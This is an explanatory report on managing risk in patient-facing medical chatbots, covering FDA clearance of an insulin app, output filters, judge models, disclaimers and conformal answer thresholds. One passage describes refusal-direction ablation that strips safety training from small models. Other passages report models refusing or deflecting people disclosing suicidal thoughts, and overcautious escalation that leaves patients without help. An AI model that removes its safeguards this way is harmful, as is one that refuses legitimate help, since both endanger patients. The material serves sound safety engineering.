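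For the clearance, UpDoc submitted software and cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but it did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists changes that UpDoc may make without a new application, such as adding insulins or languages. After any such change, the software must pass every test and keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. A maker can promise a perfect pass rate for a formula because every branch can be checked. Getting equivalent assurance for a language model that set the doses itself could take millions of test conversations.

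The conversation can still cause harm. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main danger is now a wrong fact passed to the formula, rather than an invented dose. Suppose a patient's morning reading is 82, within a target of 80 to 130, but the software records it as 182. The formula might then raise a dose of 20 units to 24. That could be dangerous, but less so than the several-fold overdose in the first insulin example. If the software made the same mistake at every adjustment, four 20% increases would roughly double the dose (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). The app allows adjustments as often as every three days, so the fourth increase could come nine days after the first, unless the clinician's maximum dose stopped the increases sooner.

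The 20% limit therefore belongs to two levels of control. It makes a sudden tenfold increase impossible, which is inherently safe design, but it only reduces the severity of a smaller error.

An error could also occur when the app gives the patient her instructions, which she can receive by voice or chat. FDA does not describe how the app words them. If a language model rephrases the result, "fourteen units" could become "forty". A maker can prevent this by inserting the calculated number into a fixed sentence.

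### Whether UpDoc is a generative AI device

In June, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. But in the autumn, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. It quoted a US health department spokesperson who wrote that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

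FDA's records confirm the clearance, the fixed dosing logic and the voice and chat features, but do not mention language models or generative AI. The evidence that UpDoc uses a language model comes from the company and from 2024 press coverage, which, according to Innolitics, reported that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4. In June, Innolitics was unsure whether the announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. The law firm McGuireWoods and Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* both connect it with the December letter.

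Both accounts could be accurate under FDA's definition. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper defines a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. UpDoc's formula produces the dose, and patients can enter their data by keypad, so FDA may regard the language model as an optional interface. But the model is arguably integral whenever a patient relies on it to report a symptom that should lock the app.

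The spokesperson's statement is therefore defensible, but MedTech Dive's broader claim is probably wrong. If UpDoc describes its product accurately, a cleared device with a language model is in use. But FDA has not cleared a model that chooses insulin doses.

### Does safety training count as design?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to answer medical questions carefully. One argument for treating this training as inherently safe design is that it changes the product itself and requires nothing from the user. BSI includes the manufacturing process in the first level of control, and training is the closest thing a language model has to manufacturing. Training can fail, but so can the lock that prevents someone from reusing a syringe, and that lock is still a design control.

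On the other side, BSI's test is that the hazardous situation cannot occur, and training only makes it less likely. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, show that the ability to produce harmful text remains in the model. They recorded the internal activity of two small models as they processed harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (average activity for harmful instructions) − (average activity for harmless instructions)

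The result, d, is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. Goel and colleagues removed it at every layer while the model was running, replacing each activity vector h with h − (h · u)u, where u is d scaled to length one. Phi-4-mini then refused 12% of harmful requests instead of 95%, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% instead of 87%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.

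A patient can't do this to a chatbot on a company's servers, so these figures don't measure the risk in ordinary use. But they suggest that safety training is more like a removable safeguard than an inherently safe design.

Training seems better classed as a protective measure than as inherently safe design, especially because a model's failures are mostly systematic, whereas a syringe lock breaks at random, at a rate the maker can measure. A maker that counts training as design could claim to have used the preferred option without ever considering whether to remove the dosing function. It would be safer to estimate how much training lowers P1, the probability of a hazardous situation, and keep looking for a design that removes the hazard.

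Training can also reduce one hazard and increase another. Doshi compared three medical models with general ones on the 0-to-5 severity scale described earlier. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM were further trained on biomedical text, while Med42 was trained on clinical instructions. The table gives the change in average severity from the general model to the medical one, with statistically significant changes in bold.

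| General → medical model | High-risk medicines | Doses | Advice on urgency | Overconfident claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B → BioMistral-7B | **−0.15** | −0.08 | **−0.16** | **+0.20** |
| Phi-3.5-mini → OpenBioLLM-8B | **−0.09** | **−0.17** | +0.03 | **+0.26** |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Med42-8B | +0.02 | **−0.13** | −0.02 | −0.09 |

In one example, a patient asked whether a gel would have worked if she had bacterial vaginosis. BioMistral replied confidently about genital warts, which she had not mentioned.

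Doshi concludes that medical training changes the kind of risk without reducing the total. There is good evidence of no clear overall reduction in these six small models, but it is less certain that training traded one kind of risk for another. The judge models agreed poorly on what counted as overconfident. On the four categories where they agreed fairly well, BioMistral scored 0.17 lower than Mistral, suggesting it was somewhat safer. Phi-3.5-mini and OpenBioLLM also have different underlying designs, so training alone may not explain the gap between them.

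The fall in urgency scores may not be an improvement, because that category includes advice to call an ambulance as well as advice that a symptom can wait. A model could lower its score by leaving out emergency advice.

### Filters, reviewers and hand-over

If design can't remove a hazard, the maker can check the model's inputs and outputs. Limbic's therapy product, Unpacked, does both. According to Innolitics, one layer checks each patient message and builds a restricted prompt, and another checks each draft reply before the patient hears it. A supervising clinician receives safety alerts in real time. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic is taking part in an FDA pilot that lets companies market products without prior authorisation while they collect data from use.

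An output filter checks a draft answer against rules or with a judge model. A human reviewer can do the same job with more understanding of the patient. But people also miss errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly.

In the CARE study of medical summaries, clinicians working without help missed about half of the omissions. A tool that marked likely omissions helped somewhat, but the clinicians seem to have passed over some of the ones it marked.

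Reviewers did much better in the MATRIX study, where clinicians caught 95% of planted hazards. But two-thirds of those dialogues contained a hazard, so the clinicians had reason to stay suspicious. If a chatbot drafts a wrong insulin dose once in 500 conversations, a nurse who reads 100 drafts a day will see about one error a week. After hundreds of good drafts, she will probably read less carefully, so the maker should test reviewers with errors about as rare as in real use.

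Too many warnings can be as bad as too few. Doshi cites research in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of drug interaction alerts, sometimes with harmful results. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since alert systems tend to warn about minor interactions too. But a reviewer who routinely dismisses alerts may also dismiss an important one.

Human review also requires too many people at a large scale. At one minute per conversation, reviewing 10 million health conversations a day would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A clinic can review every draft for a few hundred patients, but the maker of a general chatbot has to choose which conversations a person sees, usually with an automatic filter. Reviewers then can't catch errors in conversations the filter misses.

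Handing the patient over to a clinician avoids some of these problems because the clinician talks to her directly instead of approving a draft, but it works only if someone answers. At two in the morning, telling a patient that a nurse will call back can be worse than advising her to go to hospital, because she may stay at home and wait.

### "Talk to your doctor"

Disclaimers are the easiest control to add to any answer. FDA's discussion paper considers whether the words "talk to your doctor" make an answer less directive. Law firms and consultants describe its position differently. Innolitics reports that the phrase does not make an answer less directive, Hall Render reports that it may not, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is still considering the question. Innolitics's reading seems right in substance, because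 "Take 12 units, but talk to your doctor" still gives the patient a dose she can inject before she reaches a doctor.

Doshi's scoring does nearly the opposite, because it doesn't count a claim as overconfident if the chatbot adds a hedge such as "see your provider". "This is not a heart attack" would therefore pass if the chatbot added those words, even though the patient might still stay at home.

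A disclaimer on every answer also doesn't help the patient identify which answers are wrong. In the insulin example, patients read a wrong dose in one of every 5,000 conversations. If every patient obeyed the disclaimer, nurses would take 5,000 calls for each wrong dose they caught. After phoning several times and hearing that the dose was fine, a patient has little reason to phone again.

A better warning would appear only when the chatbot was likely to be wrong. That requires a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, but Doshi cites research in which models gave correct and incorrect medical answers with nearly identical confidence. The warning should also name a specific action. "Do not inject until you have checked when you last took insulin" is more useful than "talk to your doctor" because the patient can follow it at home.

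The usual disclaimer, "talk to your doctor", can even be dangerous, for example when someone has crushing chest pain. Doshi cites a 1993 study of heart attack patients in which going through a family doctor nearly doubled the time it took to reach hospital.

BSI also includes user training at this level. UpDoc can train the clinicians who set up its app, but OpenAI can hardly train the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week.

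### Controls that cause harm

Refusal is the clearest example of a chatbot control that creates a new risk. It can keep harmful text from a patient, but it can also leave someone in danger without a useful reply.

Goel and colleagues tested eight models on posts by people who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The posts came from three collections: 1,504 from a Reddit support forum, 1,500 from a set of social media posts annotated for self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model answered each post under four conditions:

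- with the post alone
- with labels that identified themes of suicide or self-harm in the post
- with a protocol developed with clinicians, which told the model to acknowledge the distress, check on the person's safety and help them find support
- with both the labels and the protocol

GPT-5-nano judged whether each model refused or deflected, and checked the answers for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information.

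When given only the post, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 10% to 19% of the time. Most of the other models rarely did. The labels reduced refusals but did not improve the answers. On the Reddit posts, the share of answers with at least one fault rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none.

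| Model | Answers with a fault, post alone | Answers with a fault, with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

Llama's refusals on these posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2% as the faults increased. On the posts from X, the labels reduced the share of Gemma's answers that ignored people's distress, but the share with false information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These errors included unreliable support resources and inappropriate advice to escalate. A maker that judged the labels only by the refusal rate would have thought they were an improvement.

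The protocol worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 combinations of model and collection, and it reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the labels and the protocol, only 1.9% to 3.3% of answers to the Reddit posts had a fault.

That result probably overstates the benefit. Much of what the protocol requires also improves a model's score on the list of faults, and overlapping teams developed both. The models also answered single posts instead of holding conversations, and nobody measured what happened to people who read the answers. Still, a maker can add such a protocol with little effort and test it in its own product.

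The experiment on the models' internal activity suggests why refusal is hard to adjust. Goel and colleagues calculated the refusal direction in that activity without using suicide-related instructions, but it still predicted which suicidal posts Phi-4-mini and Llama would refuse. When they removed it from Llama, refusals in a sample of Reddit posts fell from 34% to 0.3%, while answers with a fault rose from 48% to 72%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often may therefore also make it turn away more people who need help, and reversing that training may not produce good answers.

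Caution can cause harm in emergency advice too. Arnold & Porter note that FDA raises safety concerns about tools that escalate too much or too little. Innolitics reports that refusing too often would count as a failure in the tests FDA is considering. UpDoc's lock can cause similar harm. If a patient with high blood sugar reports an unlisted symptom, such as an itchy rash, UpDoc tells her to seek care instead of giving her a new dose. If she can't get an appointment, her blood sugar may stay high for weeks.

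The maker has to add each of these harms to the hazard list and estimate its risk. For example, a filter might prevent one overdose in every 10,000 insulin conversations but delay treatment for dangerously low blood sugar in one in every 2,000. If an overdose and a delay are equally likely to injure the patient, and the injuries are equally severe, the filter causes five times as much harm as it prevents.

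### When generality is the product

Inherently safe design usually removes something, and the maker of a general chatbot can remove little. UpDoc could leave dosing to a formula because its conversation has a narrow purpose and a clinician enters a plan for each patient. A general chatbot would need a similar formula for every medicine and a reliable prescription for every user.

A general model's ability to suggest an insulin dose comes from the same parameters that let it explain what insulin is, read a label and use numbers. Even a model that had seen no insulin doses in training could guess one. To block doses, the maker needs a filter to detect them. Blocking them is therefore a protective measure, even though it looks like removing a function.

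Confining the task is just as difficult. Crowell & Moring report FDA's view that open-ended inputs and multiple subtasks make it harder to confine a product's intended use. Innolitics advises makers to restrict inputs and outputs so that users can't use a medical device as a general chatbot. That is sound advice for a diabetes app, but a general-purpose model restricted this way would no longer be general-purpose.

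A general chatbot could pass insulin questions to a dosing tool like UpDoc's. That would prevent the model from inventing doses in the conversations it passed on, but the software would have to recognise insulin questions first, and it might miss one about "my evening pen". The maker could instead build a separate health section with fixed topics and no free text. A patient who disliked its limits could still ask the same question in the ordinary chat window, so the maker would have to restrict that window too to protect her.

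For most health questions, the maker of a general chatbot has to rely on protective measures, above all checking each answer before the patient sees it.

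## Deciding whether a single answer may be released

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer judges risk over many uses. It can estimate, for example, that one insulin conversation in 10,000 ends with a patient trusting a wrong dose. That frequency applies to the conversations as a group, while the draft answer awaiting release either contains a wrong dose or doesn't.

If software puts the chance that this dose is wrong at 0.5%, then about one in 200 of the drafts it treats as similar to this one is wrong. A different check would group the drafts differently. A check that reads only the text might put the chance at 0.5%, while one that also uses the patient's injection record might put it at 60% because she injected an hour ago. Both figures could be accurate for their groups.

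That is why the answer gate counts only as a protective measure, and the maker has to verify its effect over many drafts. In the earlier invented chain, the gate misses one wrong dose in ten, so about one insulin conversation in 5,000 still delivers a wrong dose. A draft that passes the gate is roughly ten times less likely to be wrong than an unchecked one, but the maker still has to use the acceptability criteria to decide whether one in 5,000 is tolerable.

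### A procedure for the gate

A maker can build a procedure for a single answer from the standard's concepts:

1. Classify the request, for example as a question about a dose, a symptom or general information.
2. Assign a severity to the harm that would follow if the answer were wrong and the patient acted on it.
3. Estimate the chance that the answer is wrong and that harm follows.
4. Estimate the harm of withholding the answer, in the same units.
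5. Release, revise, escalate or withhold, whichever leaves the least expected harm.

Clinicians can set the severities in advance for each class of request, so the software only has to pick the class. If it picks the wrong one, such as by filing a question about "my evening pen" under general information, every later step uses the wrong figures.

The severities also have to be on a scale where 1,000 means a thousand times as bad as 1, which rules out the usual five levels. Somebody has to decide how many evenings of mildly high blood sugar are as bad as one seizure. That is uncomfortable, but any gate that sometimes withholds answers already relies on such a comparison, even if nobody has stated it.

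### The same draft, two right decisions

Take the woman with high blood sugar before dinner again. The figures are illustrative. The chatbot drafts a dose, with a 0.5% chance that it is wrong and a 5% chance that a wrong dose harms her. The harm has a severity of 1,000. The expected harm of releasing the draft is:

0.005 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.25

Withholding the answer does some harm too. If she can reach a clinician, she loses a little time, which scores 0.1. If she can't, she may guess the dose or leave her blood sugar high all night, which scores 0.5.

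| | Clinician reachable | Nobody reachable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release the dose | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Withhold it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Less harmful choice | Withhold | Release |

The draft is the same in both columns. The right decision depends on whether someone will answer the phone, and the software may have no information about that.

It can still use a probability. If the chance that she can reach a clinician is q, withholding has an expected harm of 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q), which equals 0.25 when q is 62.5%. If q is higher than that, the gate should withhold the dose.

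Better still, the chatbot could ask her whether she has someone to call. When q is exactly 62.5%, releasing and withholding both have an expected harm of 0.25. If the chatbot asks first, it can withhold the dose from patients who have someone to call and release it to the others. This lowers the average expected harm by more than a third, to about 0.16, provided that patients answer correctly and the delay does no damage. A revised answer might reduce the harm further, for instance by leaving out the dose but telling her where her prescription lists it and which symptoms need an ambulance.

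The result is sensitive to the inputs. With a severity of 300 instead of 1,000, releasing scores 0.075 and becomes the better choice in both columns. I would not expect two groups of clinicians to agree on such figures to within a factor of three, so a maker should check which decisions stay the same under a change of that size and send the rest to a person where one is available.

The calculation can also conflict with the maker's criteria. Drafts like this one harm one patient in 4,000, but the example criterion given earlier allowed severe low blood sugar in fewer than one in a million insulin conversations. Even if a gate chose the lesser harm every time, the product would miss that criterion by a factor of 250. The maker would then need a better way of producing doses, because no release rule can correct the drafts.

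### Asking the patient or handing over

Many systems let a model only answer or abstain, so they treat a patient who has left out a fact the same way as a patient who needs a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, separated the two cases by letting models name a diagnosis, request one more piece of information or hand the case to a clinician. They tested three models on 50 synthetic diagnostic cases, showing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence in each, which made 200 situations.

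The models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 still asked for more evidence half the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. A maker that replaces one model with another could therefore change how often patients get an answer, a question or a referral, even if its release rule stays the same.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with all three options to its results when it could only decide or abstain. With the third option, asking a question, Qwen turned 14 of 32 wrong diagnoses into correct ones or referrals, but it lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses it had made by itself. The overall rate of wrong diagnoses barely changed. Qwen also did not choose its questions especially well. It was right in 65% of the cases it decided after an answer to its own question, and in 67% after an answer to a randomly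 picked question.

The numbers are small, and the study doesn't include a clinical judgment of which action was best in each case. But they suggest that when clinicians can specify which question to ask, a maker should not leave that choice to the model. For an insulin dose, the gate can require the time of the last injection before it checks any draft.

Handing a patient over to a clinician has its own risks. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. The maker should therefore measure what happens to escalated patients and include any harm in step 4.

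### Why most flags are false alarms

The estimate in step 3 often comes from a judge model, whose test scores can mislead. In the MATRIX study by Lim and colleagues, 93% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were right, but two-thirds of the test dialogues contained a hazard. That percentage would likely be lower where hazards are rarer.

Suppose instead that 500 of 100,000 real dialogues (0.5%) are hazardous. The table compares Gemini with GPT-4.1, the most balanced judge in the same study.

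| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of hazardous dialogues caught) | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Specificity (share of safe dialogues passed) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Hazardous dialogues missed | 0 or 1 | 40 |
| Safe dialogues flagged | About 15,900 | About 7,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3% | 6% |

There are now 199 safe dialogues for every hazardous one, so the same judge, even with a modest false-alarm rate, flags far more safe dialogues than hazardous ones. The clinicians in the study took about five minutes per dialogue. At that speed, people would need about 1,370 hours to check Gemini's flags and 620 hours to check GPT-4.1's.

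A judge can be useful even if only 3% of its flags are correct, because a flag raises the chance of a hazard from 0.5% to 3%. If each hazard is a wrong dose like the one above, releasing a flagged answer has an expected harm of 0.03 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 1.5. That is worse than withholding it, even when the patient can't reach anyone, so the gate should withhold the answer although it is probably fine.

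The choice between the two judges is less obvious. The next table uses the same illustrative figures and shows the total expected harm over all 100,000 dialogues if the gate withholds every flagged answer.

| | Clinicians reachable | Nobody reachable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Withhold what Gemini 2.5 Pro flags | 1,700 | 8,200 |
| Withhold what GPT-4.1 flags | 2,700 | 5,700 |
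| Withhold everything | 10,000 | 50,000 |

Gemini is the better judge during clinic hours, when a false alarm only leads to a phone call. GPT-4.1 is better at night, even though it misses 40 hazards, because each false alarm then leaves a patient without help. A manufacturer that chose its judge by sensitivity alone would wrongly use Gemini at night too.

Running GPT-4.1 on everything Gemini flags would cut the false alarms. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, about 1,100 safe dialogues would remain flagged and 29% of flags would be correct. The pair would still miss about 40 hazards. Their errors are also probably related, since wording that leads one language model to flag a safe dialogue is likely to lead another to flag it too.

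### A judge built for medical answers

The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that checks medical answers. It reads a draft answer, the conversation and a set of criteria, then outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a reason. The application using the model decides whether to accept the answer, request a revision or refer it to a person. To help with revisions, the developers also trained the model to point to the faulty sentence or, for an omission, to the place where the missing warning belongs.

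They tested it on 7,294 pairs of answers. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, so a judge cannot score well just by recognising dangerous topics. Physicians reviewed 500 examples in each of the benchmark's three domains and found 96% to 99% of the labels correct. The table shows F1 scores for the largest version (27 billion parameters) and three general models; random guessing would score about 50.

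| Judge | Mean of all 11 tests | Drug interactions | Contraindications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingSante MedGuard | 87.4 | 59.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8 | 57.2 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9 | 50.7 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.3 | 47.8 | 58.3 |

The average hides poor results on the drug tests, which matter most for someone on several medicines. In these tests, the judge has to decide whether a medicine conflicts with something else in the patient's history, and none of the four judges does much better than chance. A maker whose chatbot discusses medicines should probably use a drug database for that check and keep the judge for other hazards.

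Because half the answers in the benchmark are unsafe, the scores are a poor guide to how often the judge would flag safe answers in real use. If the judge misses hazards and flags safe answers at the same rate, an F1 of 87.4 corresponds roughly to a sensitivity and specificity of 0.874. Among 100,000 answers with 500 hazards, the judge would then miss 63 hazards and flag about 12,500 safe answers. At the drug-interaction score of 59.1, it would miss about 205 hazards and flag about 40,700 safe answers.

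The labels also don't provide everything the gate's procedure needs. The model marks an answer as unsafe if it contains an error or if missing information leaves a serious doubt. That is a cautious rule for a filter, but an error calls for a correction and missing information calls for a question to the patient, so the application has to use the reason as well as the label. The labels don't indicate severity either. In the training examples on drug interactions, major, moderate and minor interactions all count as unsafe.

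In one failed experiment in the report, the developers tried a different kind of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and the judge drifted towards calling answers safe. The smallest version's score on drug interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6. The developers noticed because they had a test set. A maker that updates its judge without repeating the verification could put a much more lenient one into service and notice only that complaints about refusals had fallen.

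### Judging replies to suicidal users

Clinicians don't always agree on what a safe answer is, which limits how well anyone can verify a judge. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. They simulated 90 conversations between three general-purpose chatbots and language models playing users. Six clinicians employed by the mental health company Spring Health rated the conversations, with three clinicians rating each one.

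The clinicians rated five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, including whether it noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care. They rated each aspect that applied to the conversation as best practice, flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone, or having a high potential for harm. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, reached 0.81 agreement with the clinicians' majority view.

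The 0.81 is an average over all ratings, but a gate depends mainly on the worst ones. A majority of the clinicians found high potential for harm in 106 cases. Of the four judge models, GPT-5.2 rated the largest share of these cases as highly harmful, at 85%, and still missed 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest share, at 77%.

Running the same judge model again would not help much. Each model's judgments agreed almost perfectly across five runs (0.92 to 0.98), so a second run would mostly repeat the first run's misses. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judge models.

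The clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. Most often, one saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. No judge can agree with both, so a maker that needs a single standard will have to write more specific rules, such as one stating exactly when a chatbot must ask about suicidal thoughts.

VERA-MH rates a whole conversation, so it suits the version gate better than the answer gate. The most frequent serious fault was that the chatbot never asked whether the user was suicidal or in danger. This fault cannot be identified from a single reply. A first reply that offers sympathy without asking may be good, but the omission has become dangerous by the fifth. An answer gate would need a record of the conversation as well as the draft, so that it could apply a rule such as "do not release a third reply after a sign of risk unless the chatbot has asked".

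The simulated users also limit the result. Bentley and colleagues scripted some to reveal their thoughts openly and others to be vague, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the script only 37% of the time. The test may therefore include too few of the guarded users whose risk is hardest to detect.

### Answering only above a threshold

A different approach, which researchers call selective answering, is to let the chatbot answer only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold. The score might come from a judge model or from how often repeated attempts produce the same answer. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among released answers but leaves more patients without an answer.

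With conformal risk control, the maker can set the threshold by a statistical test rather than by feel. The test uses a calibration set, a sample of drafts that experts have already marked as right or wrong. Suppose 1,000 calibration drafts score above 0.9 and three of them are wrong. If the true error rate above that threshold were 1%, the maker would expect ten errors and would see three or fewer only about 1% of the time. The maker can therefore be fairly sure that the true rate is below 1%.

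In general, the maker chooses a target error rate α and a tolerance δ, and the method looks for a threshold at which:

P(error rate among released answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ at 5%, at most about one maker in 20 would draw a calibration sample so unrepresentative that the threshold set from it lets through too many errors. A maker that tries many thresholds must correct for the number tried, because one of them could pass by chance. The test works even with a poor confidence score, though the chatbot will then answer few questions or none.

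There is also a minimum share of answers that any such method must withhold, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, explains. Let μ be the model's error rate before any withholding. In the best case, every withheld answer is a wrong one. Withholding a share w then leaves μ − w errors among 1 − w answers, so:

(μ − w) / (1 − w) ≤ α, and therefore w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

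A model that is wrong 24% of the time has to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reach a 10% error rate. Real judges need to withhold far more than this minimum. In the base-rate example, GPT-4.1 flagged 7.4% of the dialogues to reduce hazards from 0.5% to about 0.04%, which a perfect judge could have done by withholding 0.46%.

### Medical tests of selective answering

Agreement between repeated answers is a popular confidence score, but a model can repeat the same mistake. In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a system based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered each medical exam question eight times. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed at once for 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

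Their method, ProbeGuard, looks for signs that a unanimous answer rests on a shared mistake. It checks whether the eight explanations support one another, then gives the model evidence against its answer and counts how many of the eight attempts keep it. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where it was wrong and only 3% to 6% where it was correct. The challenge therefore helps tell wrong answers from correct ones, but it left most wrong answers unchanged.

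With a target error rate of 15%, ProbeGuard released 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers, or about 32% of all the questions, and 9.0% of the released answers were wrong. With more calibration questions it could also meet a 10% target, but then it released only 22% of the unanimous answers. Although the method met both targets, an error rate of 9% would still be far too high for answers about insulin. The test also used multiple-choice questions, whose answers are much easier to mark as right or wrong than those in a conversation.

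Tighter targets need much more data. By the rule of three, certifying an error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 calibration answers above the threshold with no errors, and experts have to mark all of them.

Two other papers extend the approach. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compared several methods on eight benchmarks, including MedQA, and only its own method kept the error rate within the limit on all of them. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) splits a medical answer into separate claims, each with its own confidence score. A gate could use these scores to remove a doubtful claim and release the rest, which would often be kinder than refusing. But removing a doubtful claim such as "do not take this with warfarin" would create a dangerous omission.

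A confidence score can also stay almost the same when a patient leaves out an important detail. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that removing key details from medical questions changed models' uncertainty much less than giving the models an option to abstain. A dose drafted for a woman who hasn't mentioned her last injection may therefore score about as high as one drafted with all the facts.

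### What the guarantee assumes

Even when everything works, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across released answers. A 1% average could mean 0.5% for most patients and 10% for the one in 19 who have kidney disease. OmniMed-Jev cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the overall confidence scores look accurate. Wang and colleagues calibrate separately for different kinds of question, and a maker could do the same for groups of patients. The maker would then need a few hundred or few thousand marked answers for each group.

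The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both were drawn at random from the same source. Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. None of Kotte's data were medical, but Wang and colleagues had a related problem when they pooled calibration questions from two medical exams. The two sets had different error rates, and the method could not certify any threshold.

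This assumption can fail in many ways for a patient-facing chatbot. A new model version, a flu season or a popular video about a weight-loss drug can change what patients ask. The gate can also change it, because a patient who gets a refusal may reword the question until an answer is released. Calibration on first attempts would not measure the effect of these retries. If a judge caught 92% of wrong answers and its misses were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of five wrong answers would pass.

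Like variations of one test case, messages from one conversation are not independent. In medical microscopy, *PathoSafe* found that a certificate calibrated on individual cells held in only 20% of repeated splits of the data, because the cells came in clusters. A maker should therefore sample whole conversations, which makes calibration more expensive.

Selective answering also treats each input as fixed. *DoC* (2026) notes that these methods decide once whether to answer, whereas a medical conversation keeps changing. The woman might be told a dose in the third turn and mention in the fifth that she has already injected. By then the gate can't withhold the dose, but it can require the next reply to tell her not to inject again. Some harm also builds up over many turns, with no single answer that a threshold could have stopped.

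Finally, the calibration labels miss any kind of error that the experts don't think to check for. If nobody marking the drafts checks whether the person asking is the patient or her nine-year-old son, answers that would be wrong to give the son enter the calibration set as correct, and the certified error rate is lower than the true one.

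## Why a hazard list cannot be completed for open conversations

A maker estimates severity and probability for the hazards on its list, chooses controls for them, and tells its judge model to look for them. None of these steps covers a hazard missing from the list.

The maker of an infusion pump can hope to list nearly every hazard that matters. The pump has one intended use, accepts a limited set of inputs, fails mostly because of faults in its own parts, and stays the same until the maker changes it. A chatbot that talks with patients differs from the pump in all four respects, though more in some than in others.

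### One intended use

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that the maker of a medical language model can't rely on the intended use as its starting point. They write about the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whose risk process closely resembles the one in ISO 14971. They call the EU process "forward-walking" because the maker states the intended use and then estimates, controls and monitors the risks, in that order.

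One example is a tool that lets family doctors upload a patient's notes and chest X-ray and ask a language model for possible diagnoses. The maker intends it to help doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. It is for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, not for emergencies.

One doctor asks the model to report any signs of lung cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. To answer the second doctor, the model has to distinguish between cancer, an abscess and empyema (pus around the lung), so it now serves patients with any lung disease. The doctor's question also reveals a suspected diagnosis, and the model will tend to favor that diagnosis if the notes leave out a fact that points to a different one.

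Risk controls then create new problems. Suppose the model adds symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the patient's notes, then diagnoses empyema. The maker can hire people to mark down false statements and train the model on their ratings, but the raters may miss the error because the added symptoms are real symptoms of pneumonia that this patient just doesn't have. Training on more examples of empyema could improve the model's handling of a disease outside its intended use without stopping it from adding false symptoms.

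The tool's uses also expand after release, when doctors may try it on new diseases and new groups of patients. Monitoring under rules written for malfunctions and serious injuries will not detect a fluent answer to a question the maker never tested.

Onitiu and colleagues propose that the maker also walk backward. The idea comes from backward chaining in computer science, where a program starts with a hypothesis and works back to the facts that would support it. The maker starts with what the model can do within a language task, such as answering questions, and works out which uses could follow. On the way it has to settle three things:

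- which questions the model can handle, how users must word them, and when the answers meet a clinical need
- which risks each control removes, and which it leaves for which questions
- which failures, such as invented facts, will persist in use, and how far use may drift before the maker has to act

Parts of the paper's argument are weaker than they look. Under ISO 14971 the maker defines the intended use, so a user's question about an abscess does not change it. The question is a foreseeable misuse, which the standard already requires the maker to analyse. A model with fixed parameters also doesn't learn new diseases from its users. It could discuss an abscess on the day of release, before anyone had asked. The maker can also test for invented facts and put an upper limit on their frequency, so it does not have to rank them by severity alone, as the paper suggests it must.

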